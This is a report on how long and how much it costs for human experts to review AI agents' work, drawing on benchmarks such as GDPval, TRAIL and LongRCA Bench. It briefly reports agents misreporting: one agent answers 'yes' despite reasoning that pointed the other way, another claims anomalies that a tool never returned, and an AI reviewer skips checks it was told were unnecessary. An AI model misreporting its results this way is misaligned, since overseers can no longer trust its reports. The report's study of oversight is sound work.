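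An AI model can do a first pass cheaply. Han and colleagues' full evaluation of a report, including claim checking, costs about $0.50 to $1.00. In their tests, the model they chose to extract claims found 91 percent of the claims experts had identified, and the checker's verdicts had an F1 of 0.87. If the checker flagged ten claims out of 60, an expert could recheck those in half an hour. The expert would save two and a half hours but miss the false claims that weren't flagged.

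Even when every claim in a report matches its source, an expert still has to judge whether the sources are reliable and whether anything is missing. Huang and colleagues point out that checking a report's statements cannot reveal what it leaves out. A memo on the vaccine fund could cite 60 accurate facts and never mention the risk that a donor government stops paying. Only someone who knows the subject would notice the omission, and it is hard to say how long that takes.

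### METR's tasks for expert judges

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers abilities that matter for AI research. It includes the software tasks behind METR's time horizon and some open-ended tasks, such as designing evaluations, where METR's own staff scored the designs.

The scale had a "bar" for usefulness. Newsroom America reports that models' designs had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5's were "borderline above the bar". The second rating is hard to reconcile with the staff's finding that none of the designs was useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes the results to mean that the newest designs were promising but still not usable.

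Neither account gives the time that the staff spent reviewing each design. METR's staff were the clients and already knew what kind of evaluation they needed, so they probably spent less time on background than an outsider would.

An expert who judges a research design quickly is partly predicting whether it will work. In an hour, an expert might read a proposal for an AI evaluation and find a fatal flaw, such as a task that models could solve by looking up the answer. If there is no such flaw, the only sure way to find out whether the evaluation works is to build it and run it on several models, which could take days. A review that includes this trial run would take much longer, relative to the time spent designing the evaluation, than one that stops at the written proposal.

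Faisal reports that METR had only a few judgment tasks and that most human completion times in its new task set were estimates. Even if METR published the judging times, dividing them by estimated task times would give only a rough ratio. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, described such tasks as "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

A second judgment task needs no new expert reviews. In it, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. The task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, one of five that METR (2026) used to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes the dataset, which has 287 argued positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. A human rater has already scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales: overall quality, centrality, strength, correctness,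 clarity, dead weight and whether it sticks to a single issue.

The model scores the same critiques, and a formula measures how far its scores are from the rater's. With Δ for the difference between the two, the penalty for most critiques is

0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|.

A model that rates a critique's overall quality 0.2 too high and matches the rater on everything else gets a penalty of 0.1. If the rater scored the critique's clarity below 0.5, only overall quality and clarity count, with equal weight.

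This means experts have to score the critiques only once. Assuming ten minutes per critique, scoring all 763 would have taken about 127 hours, but the scores can be reused for every later model. That must have helped METR when it tested Opus 5.5 with ten business days of access.

The method works only because the thing being judged stays the same. Each evaluation a model designs is new, so somebody has to read it. The formula also treats the human rater's scores as correct. That is a strong assumption in philosophy, where competent readers can easily disagree about how strong an objection is.

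### Peer review

Academic peer review is the most familiar example of experts judging long research work. Surveys of academics usually find that reviewing one journal paper takes around five hours. Assuming the paper took 500 hours, or about three months' work, the ratio of review time to time spent on the paper is 0.01 for one review and 0.03 for three. The actual time spent on a paper varies enormously between fields.

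The ratio is so low partly because referees leave a lot unchecked. Checking 60 claims at three minutes each would take three of their five hours, so most referees look up only the references that seem doubtful. They rarely rerun the analysis. They trust the authors, who have reputations to lose, to have reported their data honestly.

Experts have less reason to give an agent the same trust. The graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study needed days, several times the usual five hours. Some of the difference may come from the grading procedure, and a study of two papers is too small for a reliable average. But a journal that allowed five hours to referee each AI-written paper could easily run short of referees.

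### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the expert

In mathematics, reviewers can avoid most of the checking if the author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof and the author has added no unproved assumptions, the formal theorem is true for practical purposes.

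Machine checking removes the part of the review that grows with the length of the proof. Suppose a referee needs an hour per page to check a conventional 60-page proof, or 60 hours in total. For a machine-checked version, the referee might read only the theorem and the ten definitions it depends on. At 15 minutes for each of these 11 items, that takes under three hours, even if the proof is 600 pages long. The ratio of review time to task time therefore falls as proofs get longer. The figures of an hour per page and 15 minutes per item are invented, and unfamiliar definitions can take far longer.

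The referee still has to confirm that the formal theorem means what the author says it means. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because that number system has no negatives. A theorem that uses this subtraction carelessly may be true in Lean but different from the one mathematicians care about. A definition can also be so strict that nothing satisfies it, which makes any statement about all such objects true but worthless.

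The program also cannot check whether a result is new or interesting, or whether the method would help with other problems. A mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem is true still has to study the argument, and a formal proof written for a computer can be harder to read than an ordinary one.

No program can verify most research reports the way Lean verifies a proof. A program can check the arithmetic in an investment memo, and an AI model can compare its claims with the cited pages, but the recommendation depends on how likely a donor is to keep paying and how much risk the client can bear. An expert has to judge both again for each new memo.

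## Full records of agent runs in TRAIL and Counsel

Reviewing the full trace of an agent's run can take longer than doing the task. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators spent 30 minutes reading the trace of a web research task and 40 minutes reading that of a coding task. Four rounds of checking added 80 minutes to each. An experienced engineer would need about an hour for one of the coding tasks, so a single reading takes about 0.67 times as long as the task, and a reading with all the checks takes about twice as long.

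A maintainer who reviews a code change sees only the final version, but a trace also contains the detours and mistakes. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a team of agents correctly named the actor Bill McCutcheon, but the final answer hid two problems. When the lead agent asked another agent to confirm that McCutcheon was an actor, the second agent answered "yes" even though its reasoning pointed to a software engineer. The team had also wasted eight search cycles.

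### What a trace reader does

Patronus AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, built TRAIL from 148 traces of agent runs. In some, agents answered questions from *GAIA* (2023), which often require web searches and other tools. In others, they tried to fix bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and in debugging logs read the traces.

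An annotator goes through the trace in order, one call to an AI model or tool at a time. For each error, the annotator notes the step, picks a category, copies the evidence, describes what went wrong and rates the impact as low, medium or high. The annotator then scores the whole run from 1 to 5 on reliability, security, planning and how well the agent followed its instructions.

In one coding trace, an agent looking through a project's files printed an entire output despite a 500-character limit in its instructions. The annotator rated this a medium-impact error. The agent also printed the first 20 characters of the file list instead of the first 20 entries (low impact), and decided without further checks that the list did not seem to contain file paths (high impact).

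The annotators found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace. They did not check facts outside the trace, such as whether a web page was accurate, and doing so would have taken longer.

Machine learning researchers then checked the annotations in four rounds of about 20 minutes each, bringing the total to about 110 minutes for a web research trace and 120 for a coding trace. In the 63 traces that Deshpande and colleagues used to measure agreement, reviewers changed the annotations on about 62 of 1,141 steps, or one per trace. If the other traces were similar, 80 minutes of checking corrected the annotations on about one step. Deshpande and colleagues interpret the small number of changes as high agreement. But the reviewers were correcting existing annotations, and people annotating from scratch could agree much less.

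### Reading with an AI's suggestions

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reduced the reviewers' work by having AI models look for errors first. Three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, saw the whole trace next to the models' comments but judged only the flagged steps. They could mark a comment as correct, as pointing to a real error but explaining it badly, or as a false alarm. Reviewing a trace took about 20 minutes for customer service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and 30 minutes for data analysis tasks from DA-Code.

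Review times in Counsel are only about ten minutes shorter than those for a single reading in TRAIL. The comparison is loose because the tasks and agents differ, but it suggests that much of the time goes into understanding the run, which a reviewer has to do before judging even one flagged step.

The readers rated 49 percent of the 1,131 AI comments as correct and 25 percent as false alarms. They did not look for errors that the AI had missed, and Pisupati and colleagues excluded traces that had no flags. A reviewer who had to find every error would probably need more than 20 or 30 minutes.

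The shortest review times are in *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), where reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each of 225 traces. The agents answered questions about industrial equipment. In one run, a tool for detecting anomalies in a chiller's water flow returned nothing, but the last agent reported anomalies.

The reviewers looked only for hallucinations, meaning claims or actions that the evidence or instructions did not support. They checked whether the right agent had carried out each step and whether its reasoning fitted the results, then recorded where any hallucination began. This narrower job probably explains much of the speed. Some traces were also very short, such as the one about the chiller, which has four steps.

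Each file also contained an AI's verdict, which the reviewers were told to ignore until they had reached their own. In traces where both the AI and the reviewers found a hallucination, the AI missed 15 of the 19 cases of faulty logic that the reviewers identified, so a reader who checked only the AI's findings would have missed those 15 too.

### Comparing reading time with task time

Pisupati and colleagues write that an experienced engineer takes about an hour to complete a SWE-bench task and that annotating a trace takes about two. The two-hour figure comes from TRAIL and covers the first reading and the four rounds of checking. A single reading takes 40 minutes. The one-hour figure is a rough one for SWE-bench as a whole. If tasks in the Lite version average less than 40 minutes, even a single reading takes longer than the task.

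For the web research questions, *GAIA* provides an upper limit on the task time. Each question took about two hours of people's time to create, which covers one person writing and answering it, two others answering it independently, and any repairs. If the first person needed at least as long as each of the others, answering took at most 40 minutes on average (120/3). The true figure is probably much lower, because questions at the two easier of GAIA's three levels generally need no more than about ten steps. If a question took 15 minutes to answer, reading the agent's trace once would take twice as long.

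Counsel's readings have no measured task times to go with them, so the table uses assumed ones.

| Kind of task | Time without AI | One reading | Ratio | Ratio with TRAIL's four checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (GAIA) | At most 40 minutes | 30 minutes | At least 0.75 | At least 2.8 |
| Coding (SWE-bench) | About 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 10 minutes (assumed) | 20 minutes | 2.0 | – |
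| Data analysis (DA-Code) | 60 minutes (assumed) | 30 minutes | 0.5 | – |

Reading the record of a short task can easily take longer than doing the task, because the reader has to follow the agent's steps, including searches that found nothing useful. A person doing the task might go almost straight to the answer.

Reviewers spend the 30 or 40 minutes finding where a run went wrong and how much the error mattered. Checking whether these tasks succeeded doesn't require the trace, because GAIA questions have one correct answer and a program can test the bug fixes.

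### Minutes per step

Longer traces take more time to read, but less time per step. The table includes two more studies in which readers looked for the cause of a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts each read 289 runs by teams of agents. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science graduate students read much longer runs and named the earliest step with an error that caused the failure and that no agent later fixed.

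| Traces | Average steps | Minutes for one reading | Minutes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, automatically generated | 8 | 14 | 1.8 |
| Deshpande and colleagues, web research | 8.3 | 30 | 3.6 |
| Deshpande and colleagues, coding | 32.6 | 40 | 1.2 |
| *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, hand-crafted | 33 | 31 | 0.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 156 | 30 to 40 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

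The three experts read both short and long runs, so their times allow a rough estimate of how much of a reading is fixed. If T is the reading time in minutes and n the number of steps, the line through their two averages is

T = 8.6 + 0.68n.

By this estimate, a reader spends almost nine minutes on the task and the general setup, then about 40 seconds on each step. The formula gives 115 minutes for a trace of 156 steps. The students in LongRCA Bench typically took about a third of that.

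The students can't have read everything closely. The average trace has about 182,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 words, which would take two hours to read at an ordinary 250 words a minute. They could probably skip a lot because they had AI-written summaries of the run to help them find their way and were looking for one decisive error rather than marking every mistake.

Time per thousand tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process) is a worse measure. TRAIL's raw files average 287,000 tokens for web research and 617,000 for coding, so annotators spent about six seconds per thousand tokens on web research and four on coding. A thousand tokens is around 750 words, which is too much to read in that time. The files contain a lot of logging data and probably repeat earlier messages at each step. The same calculation for LongRCA Bench gives 40 to 53 seconds, assuming four characters per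 token.

Steps are easier to compare, but they aren't a standard unit either. A step can be a call to a model, a message or any other event the software records.

### How often readers name the same step

Two people often reached different conclusions after half an hour of reading. In LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators who had read the same trace named the same faulty step in 40.3 percent of 310 comparisons. Their choices were within five steps of each other in 50.3 percent and more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 percent. The 40.3 percent is still far above chance, since two people picking steps at random from a 156-step trace would agree less than 1 percent of the time.

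One of the failed runs helps explain the disagreement. A team of agents had to plan a trip for at most $1,200. At step 73 of 223, an agent began recording nightly accommodation prices as totals for two nights. Ten steps later it recommended a place to stay on that basis, and another agent checked the budget and approved it. The manager agent later corrected a different sum but left the accommodation at $317 instead of $634. With flights, the trip cost at least $1,230. The official answer is step 73, but a reader might easily blame the recommendation or the failed check.

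Two experts had to settle disagreements like these. Zhang and colleagues also dropped 60 of 1,200 traces, some because the cause remained unclear. The typical 30 to 40 minutes therefore does not include part of the work behind each final label.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also found less agreement on longer traces. Pairs of annotators named the same decisive step 91 percent of the time for customer service traces, which averaged 29 steps, and 67 percent of the time for coding traces, which averaged 120. The coding figure excludes 24 of the 110 coding traces because no two of the three annotators agreed on the step. Counting those as disagreements lowers it to about 52 percent. Coding is also a different kind of work, so length may not be the only cause.

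Readers agree far more often on whether a run succeeded than on which step to fix. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, two graduate students agreed on whether the run succeeded for 89 to 99 percent of traces, depending on the agent. A company can therefore rely on a single reader much more safely if it only needs a pass or fail.

Agreement can also look high when an AI has already suggested an answer. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for coding traces, and two people then reviewed each failed run. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.78 and 0.94 out of 1. Counsel's readers, who judged an AI's comments, reached 0.78 on a similar scale. Some of this agreement may come from both people accepting the same suggestion. Qi and colleagues' annotators had also seen proposals from three AI models, but none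 of the models consistently matched the final human labels.

### Runs of many hours

An agent that works for many hours might take 1,000 steps. The studies above imply very different reading times for such a run. The last column assumes that the task would take a person 40 hours.

| Pace | Time to read 1,000 steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 minutes per step, as for TRAIL's coding traces | 20 hours | 0.5 |
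| 8.6 minutes plus 0.68 per step | 11 hours | 0.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 minutes per step, as in LongRCA Bench | 3 to 4 hours | About 0.1 |

The slower estimates may be too high, because long runs contain many routine steps that a reader can skip, such as installing software or waiting for a test to finish. But a reader also has more to remember. In LongRCA Bench, half of the decisive errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end, and 28 percent occurred more than 100 steps before it. A reader of a 1,000-step run might have to connect a wrong assumption in the first hour with a failure on the second day.

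Most errors also turn out not to matter. Qi and colleagues counted 7.6 errors per failed run in a sample of 50, and the agents later repaired 62 percent of the non-decisive ones. Checking whether an error matters takes time because the reader has to look ahead for a repair or for a later step that relied on the mistake.

Researchers already avoid reading much shorter traces without help. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, which would take over three hours to read at 250 words a minute. *SearchAuditor* calls unguided reading "prohibitively slow" and uses Claude Opus 4.6 to propose where errors might be. Annotators checked every proposal against the trace and could move or reject it. They would depend on those proposals even more for a run of 1,000 steps, and could easily miss an error that the AI overlooked on the first day.

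## What one graded episode costs

Three expert reviews of one GDPval deliverable cost $258 at median US wages. Producing the deliverable with GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. The general formula for the expert's side is

C = g × R × p + D + S/N,

where g is the number of graders, R the review time in hours, p the price of an hour of an expert's time, D the average cost of settling disagreements, S the cost of the set-up work, and N the number of episodes that share it. In GDPval, three graders at 109 minutes (1.82 hours) and about $47 an hour give the $258. The $47 comes from dividing the $86 review cost by 1.82 hours.

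### Disagreements and set-up work

GDPval counts all three grades, so D is zero. A cheaper rule is to hire two graders and call a third only when they disagree. Suppose the verdict is yes or no and two graders agree 71 percent of the time, the agreement rate in GDPval. Then 29 percent of episodes need a third review, so D is about $25 and the cost falls from $258 to $197. The majority verdict stays the same, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. If the third grader is a senior expert who charges double, the cost is $222.

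Set-up work includes writing rubrics, training graders and paying for human reference work. Writing rubrics can take longer than grading, as in ProfBench. GDPval's experts ranked deliverables without a rubric, but they needed a professional's version of each task instead. At $361 each, 220 of these would cost about $79,000. GDPval also reports that each task went through an average of five human reviews before use. If each review took an hour, at $54 an hour, the reviews would add about $59,000.

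Testing one model three times on each task gives 660 episodes, so set-up costs $210 per episode and the total cost per episode is $468. Testing seven models this way gives 4,620 episodes and lowers the set-up cost to $30 per episode. Training has a smaller effect, since two hours of training for an expert who then grades 20 episodes adds six paid minutes per episode.

Human reference attempts are expensive when tasks are long. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Split across 21 agent attempts, $8,000 comes to $381 each. A usable reference could cost twice as much, since about half of the human attempts at the longer tasks in METR's original study failed.

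### The cost of a full GDPval campaign

With three attempts at each of 220 tasks and three graders per attempt, GDPval has 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes 109 minutes and costs $86, so grading one model takes about 3,600 hours and costs about $170,000. At that rate, grading all seven models in the original study would take about 25,000 hours and cost about $1.2 million.

The hours are an upper bound, because the 109 minutes cover only first gradings and an expert may have ranked several models' deliverables in one sitting. If the average over all gradings were 60 minutes, the campaign for one model would cost $94,000. If experts also ranked three AI deliverables per sitting without needing more time, it would cost $31,000, which is optimistic because each extra deliverable takes time to read. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report the number of sittings, so the cost at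 median wages could be anywhere between these figures.

A smaller campaign would save most of the money but give a less precise result. With one attempt and one grader per task, it would need 220 comparisons and cost about $19,000. For a model with GPT-5's win rate of 39 percent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 6.4 percentage points. The full 1,980 comparisons would narrow it to 2.1 points if they were all independent, but nine comparisons on the same task are not, so the real margin would probably be wider. The other $151,000 therefore makes the result at most three times as precise. A company choosing between two models with similar scores might need that precision, but one that only wants to know whether a model wins more than a quarter of the time does not.

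### What experts charge

Median wages probably understate what GDPval's experienced experts cost, and pay rates from 2025 and 2026 suggest by how much. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and grade AI models, puts its average contracted rate at $90 an hour. The average was $86 in January 2026, according to Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*

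Some specialists earn much more. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, lists advertised hourly rates of $170 for condensed matter physicists, up to $400 for civil rights attorneys and up to $120 for software engineers.

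The table applies four of these rates to GDPval's review time.

| Hourly rate | Basis | One review | Three reviews | 1,980 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $47 | Median wages in GDPval | $86 | $258 | $170,000 |
| $90 | Mercor's average | $164 | $491 | $324,000 |
| $150 | Former investment bankers | $273 | $818 | $540,000 |
| $400 | Top rate for civil rights attorneys | $727 | $2,180 | $1.44 million |

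The last total is unrealistic for GDPval, since nobody would pay an order clerk $400 an hour. But specialists can take up a large share of a mixed budget. The five tasks for lawyers in GDPval's public set need 45 comparisons, which would cost $32,700 at $400 an hour. That is almost a fifth of the $170,000 that all 220 tasks cost at median wages.

Many of these rates are for training work in general, such as writing example tasks, and grading may pay differently. The closest match is Remotive's *Pricing Economics Expert Evaluator @Mercor*, a job listing that offers $80 to $120 an hour for grading AI-made artifacts against rubrics and requires at least five years' experience. Mercor has also advertised $100 to $200 an hour for emergency physicians and $70 to $110 for software engineers.

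Pay is lower across the whole market. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour for 3,262 advertised rates in December 2026. This is close to GDPval's $47, but the advertised rates include transcription and other work that needs no professional background. Pay also varies by platform. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median typical rate of $24 on one platform and $300 on another. The two platforms probably want people with quite different experience.

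The client also pays more than the expert receives. According to the research firm Sacra, payments to contractors make up 60 to 70 percent of Mercor's gross revenue. At that share, an expert who earns $90 an hour would cost the client $129 to $150 an hour, and three GDPval reviews would cost $701 to $818. A company that uses its own staff avoids this markup but pays for their benefits and loses the other work they would have done.

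A higher hourly rate doesn't necessarily make a review more expensive. An expert paid $90 an hour who finishes in 57 minutes costs about the same as one paid $47 an hour who takes 109 minutes. No study in this area has tested whether better-paid graders are faster, or whether one such grader could replace two cheaper ones.

### RAND's figures for short answers

The research organisation RAND has published some of the most detailed figures on grading costs, but they cover short texts and non-expert graders. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated grader running on GPT-4.1 with three administrative assistants, who each marked 47 school essays, and three research assistants, who each marked 48 answers to biology questions.

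| | 47 essays | 48 biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one person | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Cost at $60 an hour | $300 | $240 |
| Cost per item | $6.38 | $5.00 |
| Automated grader, all items | $0.19 | $0.16 |

The automated grader was about 1,500 times cheaper than human grading. Dev and colleagues also calculate the cost of human grading at about $16 an hour, the price of a worker on the crowd-work platform Prolific, including the platform's fee. At that rate, grading the essays costs $80 and grading the biology answers costs $64. Dev and colleagues write that the automated grader would still be 726 times cheaper on the essays, but their figures give about 420.

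Paying these people cost little mainly because each item took them five or six minutes. At RAND's rate of $60 an hour, a 109-minute GDPval review would cost $109. PaperBench puts the cost of grading one replication of a research paper at $1,200 with a human grader and $66 with its automated grader.

The automated grader's essay scores were closer to the experts' scores than the assistants' were, by 3 percentage points of the scale. On the biology answers, the difference could have been due to chance. Both comparisons relied on existing expert scores, from two or three experienced graders for each essay and three biologists with doctorates for each biology answer. Dev and colleagues warn that anyone without such scores has to pay for them.

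For deliverables like GDPval's, checking an automated grader against three experts on 100 episodes would cost $25,800 at median wages. Spread over 4,620 episodes, this is less than $6 each, so the saving from automated grading could still be very large. The harder problem is that a grader that passes the check may be too lenient with later models, as the Remote Labor Index's grader was.

### When the expert costs more than the agent

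Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional when nobody checked its work. A deliverable cost $361 from the professional and about $0.76 from GPT-5. One expert review cost about $86, or 113 times as much as GPT-5's deliverable. GPT-5's 660 attempts would have cost about $500 to produce and up to $170,000 to grade.

Newer models can cost more to run. According to Chainew, which summarises tests by Artificial Analysis, running the 220 GDPval tasks cost $88 with GPT-5.1 ($0.40 per task) and $620 with GPT-5.2 ($2.82 per task). GPT-5.2 used six times as many tokens, and OpenAI had raised its prices by 40 percent.

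Longer tasks cost even more. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis released in June 2026, contains 91 office tasks written by people who do such work at companies like Google and McKinsey. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, reports that one attempt by the most capable model cost about $31. LangWatch's *Cost per successful task* describes an 800-fold spread between models on the benchmark, so many agents must have cost far less.

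If M is the cost of running the agent once, the expert is the larger expense when

g × R × p > M.

The next table gives the review time at which the two costs are equal, for one grader at $90 an hour.

| Agent's work | Cost of one attempt | Review time that costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GDPval | $0.76 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-5.2, GDPval | $2.82 | 1.9 minutes |
| Most capable model in June 2026, AA-Briefcase | $31 | 21 minutes |

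For office work, the expert costs more than the agent unless the review is very short. The agent can cost more when a long run produces something quick to judge. At $90 an hour, an 11.4-minute evaluation like those in the Remote Labor Index costs $17, so a $31 run would cost more than one evaluation but less than three.

How the balance shifts depends on which models a company uses. The strongest models may keep getting more expensive per task, as they did between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the price of a given level of ability is still falling. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Meta's Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 on its general index at a third of the cost per task. Experts' rates have not fallen in the same way, and Mercor's average rose slightly during the year.

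Failed attempts need reviewing too, which makes a cheap but unreliable agent a poor bargain. If w is the share of attempts that succeed, the cost per success is

(M + C)/w.

LangWatch compares an agent that costs $0.80 per run and succeeds 78 percent of the time with one that costs $0.20 and succeeds 15 percent of the time. Without review, each success costs $1.03 with the first agent and $1.33 with the second. An $86 review of each attempt raises those costs to $111 and $575.

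The effect is similar on AA-Briefcase, where the $31 model got the whole task right only 3 percent of the time. That is about $1,000 per fully correct result, or $3,900 with an $86 review of each attempt. Paying for a better agent would therefore make sense even if it were only slightly more reliable. With one $86 review per attempt, a company using a $0.76 agent that succeeds half the time could pay $10 more per run and still spend less per success if the success rate rose to 56 percent.

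## How the ratio varies with domain, artifact and grading method

The published ratios of review time to task time differ by a factor of more than a thousand. A single evaluation of a freelance project in the Remote Labor Index takes 0.0066 times as long as doing the project, while the first review of a short screen recording took almost nine times as long as the recorded work.

The screen recordings come from a benchmark in *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) that tests how well AI models judge computer work. It used 850 recordings of people doing tasks in desktop programs, which total 166 hours and average just under 12 minutes each. People did the work without AI, so a recording's length can serve as the task time. The contractor that made the recordings spent 1.7 hours per recording on a first review, 1.2 hours on a second, and 15 minutes checking that the recording failed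 a slightly different instruction.

The table compares these reviews with the other cases. Cells are empty where the researchers published no figure.

| Artifact | Task time | Review time | Ratio | How each time was measured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office deliverable (GDPval) | 6.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.27 | Task: experts' reports, checked by others. Review: monitoring software, first gradings only | Ranking against a professional's version |
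| Freelance project (Remote Labor Index) | 28.9 hours | 11.4 minutes | 0.0066 | Task: freelancers' reports. Review: average under a 20-minute limit | Whether a client would accept it |
| Small code fix (METR, March 2026) | | | | Both: maintainers' reports | Accept or request changes |
| Replicated paper (PaperBench) | 48 hours, unfinished | 20 to 40 hours | 0.42 to 0.83 | Task: hours worked. Review: rough estimate | Pass or fail on hundreds of criteria |
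| Research report (ProfBench) | | Under 7 hours | | Review: upper limit from a total that includes writing the rubric | Pass or fail on 15 to 60 criteria |
| Trace of web research (TRAIL) | At most 40 minutes | 30 minutes | At least 0.75 | Task: upper limit from the time spent creating the questions. Review: one reading | Every error and its step |
| Trace of coding (TRAIL) | About 1 hour | 40 minutes | 0.67 | Task: rough figure. Review: one reading | Every error and its step |
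| Trace with AI comments (Counsel) | | 20 to 30 minutes | | Review: approximate time per trace | Whether each comment is right |
| Screen recording, first review (AgentHorizon) | 12 minutes | 1.7 hours | 8.7 | Task: length of recording. Review: contractor's report | Quality of the recording |
| Screen recording, mistake check (AgentHorizon) | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.3 | As above | Whether it fails another instruction, and how |

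AgentHorizon's ratio of 8.7 is probably too high for ordinary work. The people in the recordings had invented the tasks, so they worked faster than a newcomer would. The contractor also added rounds of review while training its staff, and its total hours were three times the original estimate.

### The verdict

AgentHorizon provides the best evidence that review time depends on the question an expert has to answer, because its reviews all used the same recordings. The first review took about seven times as long as the mistake check, in which reviewers probably knew what to look for. For example, one instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon. Lù and colleagues barely describe the first review, but it presumably covered the whole recording, typically about 120 steps. If the same people did both, familiarity with the recordings may also have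 made the mistake check faster.

The kind of verdict graders give probably doesn't explain all of the variation. PaperBench's ratio of review time to task time is 64 to 126 times that of the Remote Labor Index. Even if marking hundreds of criteria takes seven times as long as giving one overall verdict, other causes would have to account for the remaining factor of roughly 9 to 18.

### The artifact

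Some artifacts take longer to check than others, even when the verdict is the same. *HANSEL* (2026) studied people verifying the answers of web-browsing agents, and found that verification times on three tasks differed significantly from those on the first task. The comparison covers only 88 trials, in all of which people reached the right answer. Some participants redid the task in their own browser instead of relying on the agent's answer, which pushes the ratio towards 1.

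The US Patent Office gives a junior examiner 45.1 hours to review an application in artificial intelligence and 19.7 hours for one on compound tools (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*). These are official allowances, not measured times, but they suggest that the subject alone can more than double review time.

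The table also fits the idea that animations take less time to review than programs, and that programs reviewers can run take less time than code they have to read. But this is an inference across studies, and the studies with the slowest reviews also asked for the most detailed verdicts, which could explain the difference.

### A reference answer and a familiar task

Graders in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index had a professional's version to compare with. Neither study timed reviews without one, so its effect on review time is also an inference.

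Studies of AI assistants that help reviewers find evidence come closest to testing whether a reference answer speeds up review, and their results conflict. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an assistant made people reviewing court cases more accurate and 24 to 34 percent faster. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether single sentences written by an AI were true, and every kind of assistance they tried made people slower. The court assistant may have saved people from searching through long documents, while the fact-checkers had extra material to read about a short sentence. A reference answer could speed up or slow down review, depending on how hard the work is to judge without one.

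Single studies offer weak evidence that familiarity shortens review. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) asked 147 reviewers of research proposals whether they spent a different amount of time on proposals in their own field. Of these, 69 said they spent less time, 62 about the same and 15 more. Most of the reviews took over half an hour, and all the times were self-reported. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) also finds that experienced reviewers finish sooner, but at least some of its durations include time spent waiting in a queue.

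### The quality of the work

Better work could make reviews longer, as Mazeika and colleagues expect for the Remote Labor Index. It could also make them shorter, since a reviewer who has to read everything anyway might reasonably spend less time on work from a more reliable source.

*Counting the Bandages* has a formula for the second case. If q is the share of drafts with a defect, the best checking time is

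κ ln(q/q₀),

where κ is the average time needed to find a defect that is there, and q₀ is the defect rate below which checking costs more than it saves. In one example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it costs ten hours, which makes q₀ about 0.85 percent. The best checking time is then 18 minutes if 30 percent of drafts have a defect and 6 minutes if 3 percent do. The formula assumes that the reviewer decides how long to check in advance and doesn't stop at the first problem.

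Review time also depends on how good reviewers believe the work is, and they may be wrong. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs, 30 percent of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the error rate as 3 percent, the reviewer did no checking in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the briefs. When they gave the true rate, it checked every brief and missed no errors. People may behave differently, but a company that measures short review times for a well-regarded agent should find out whether its reviewers are just trusting the agent.

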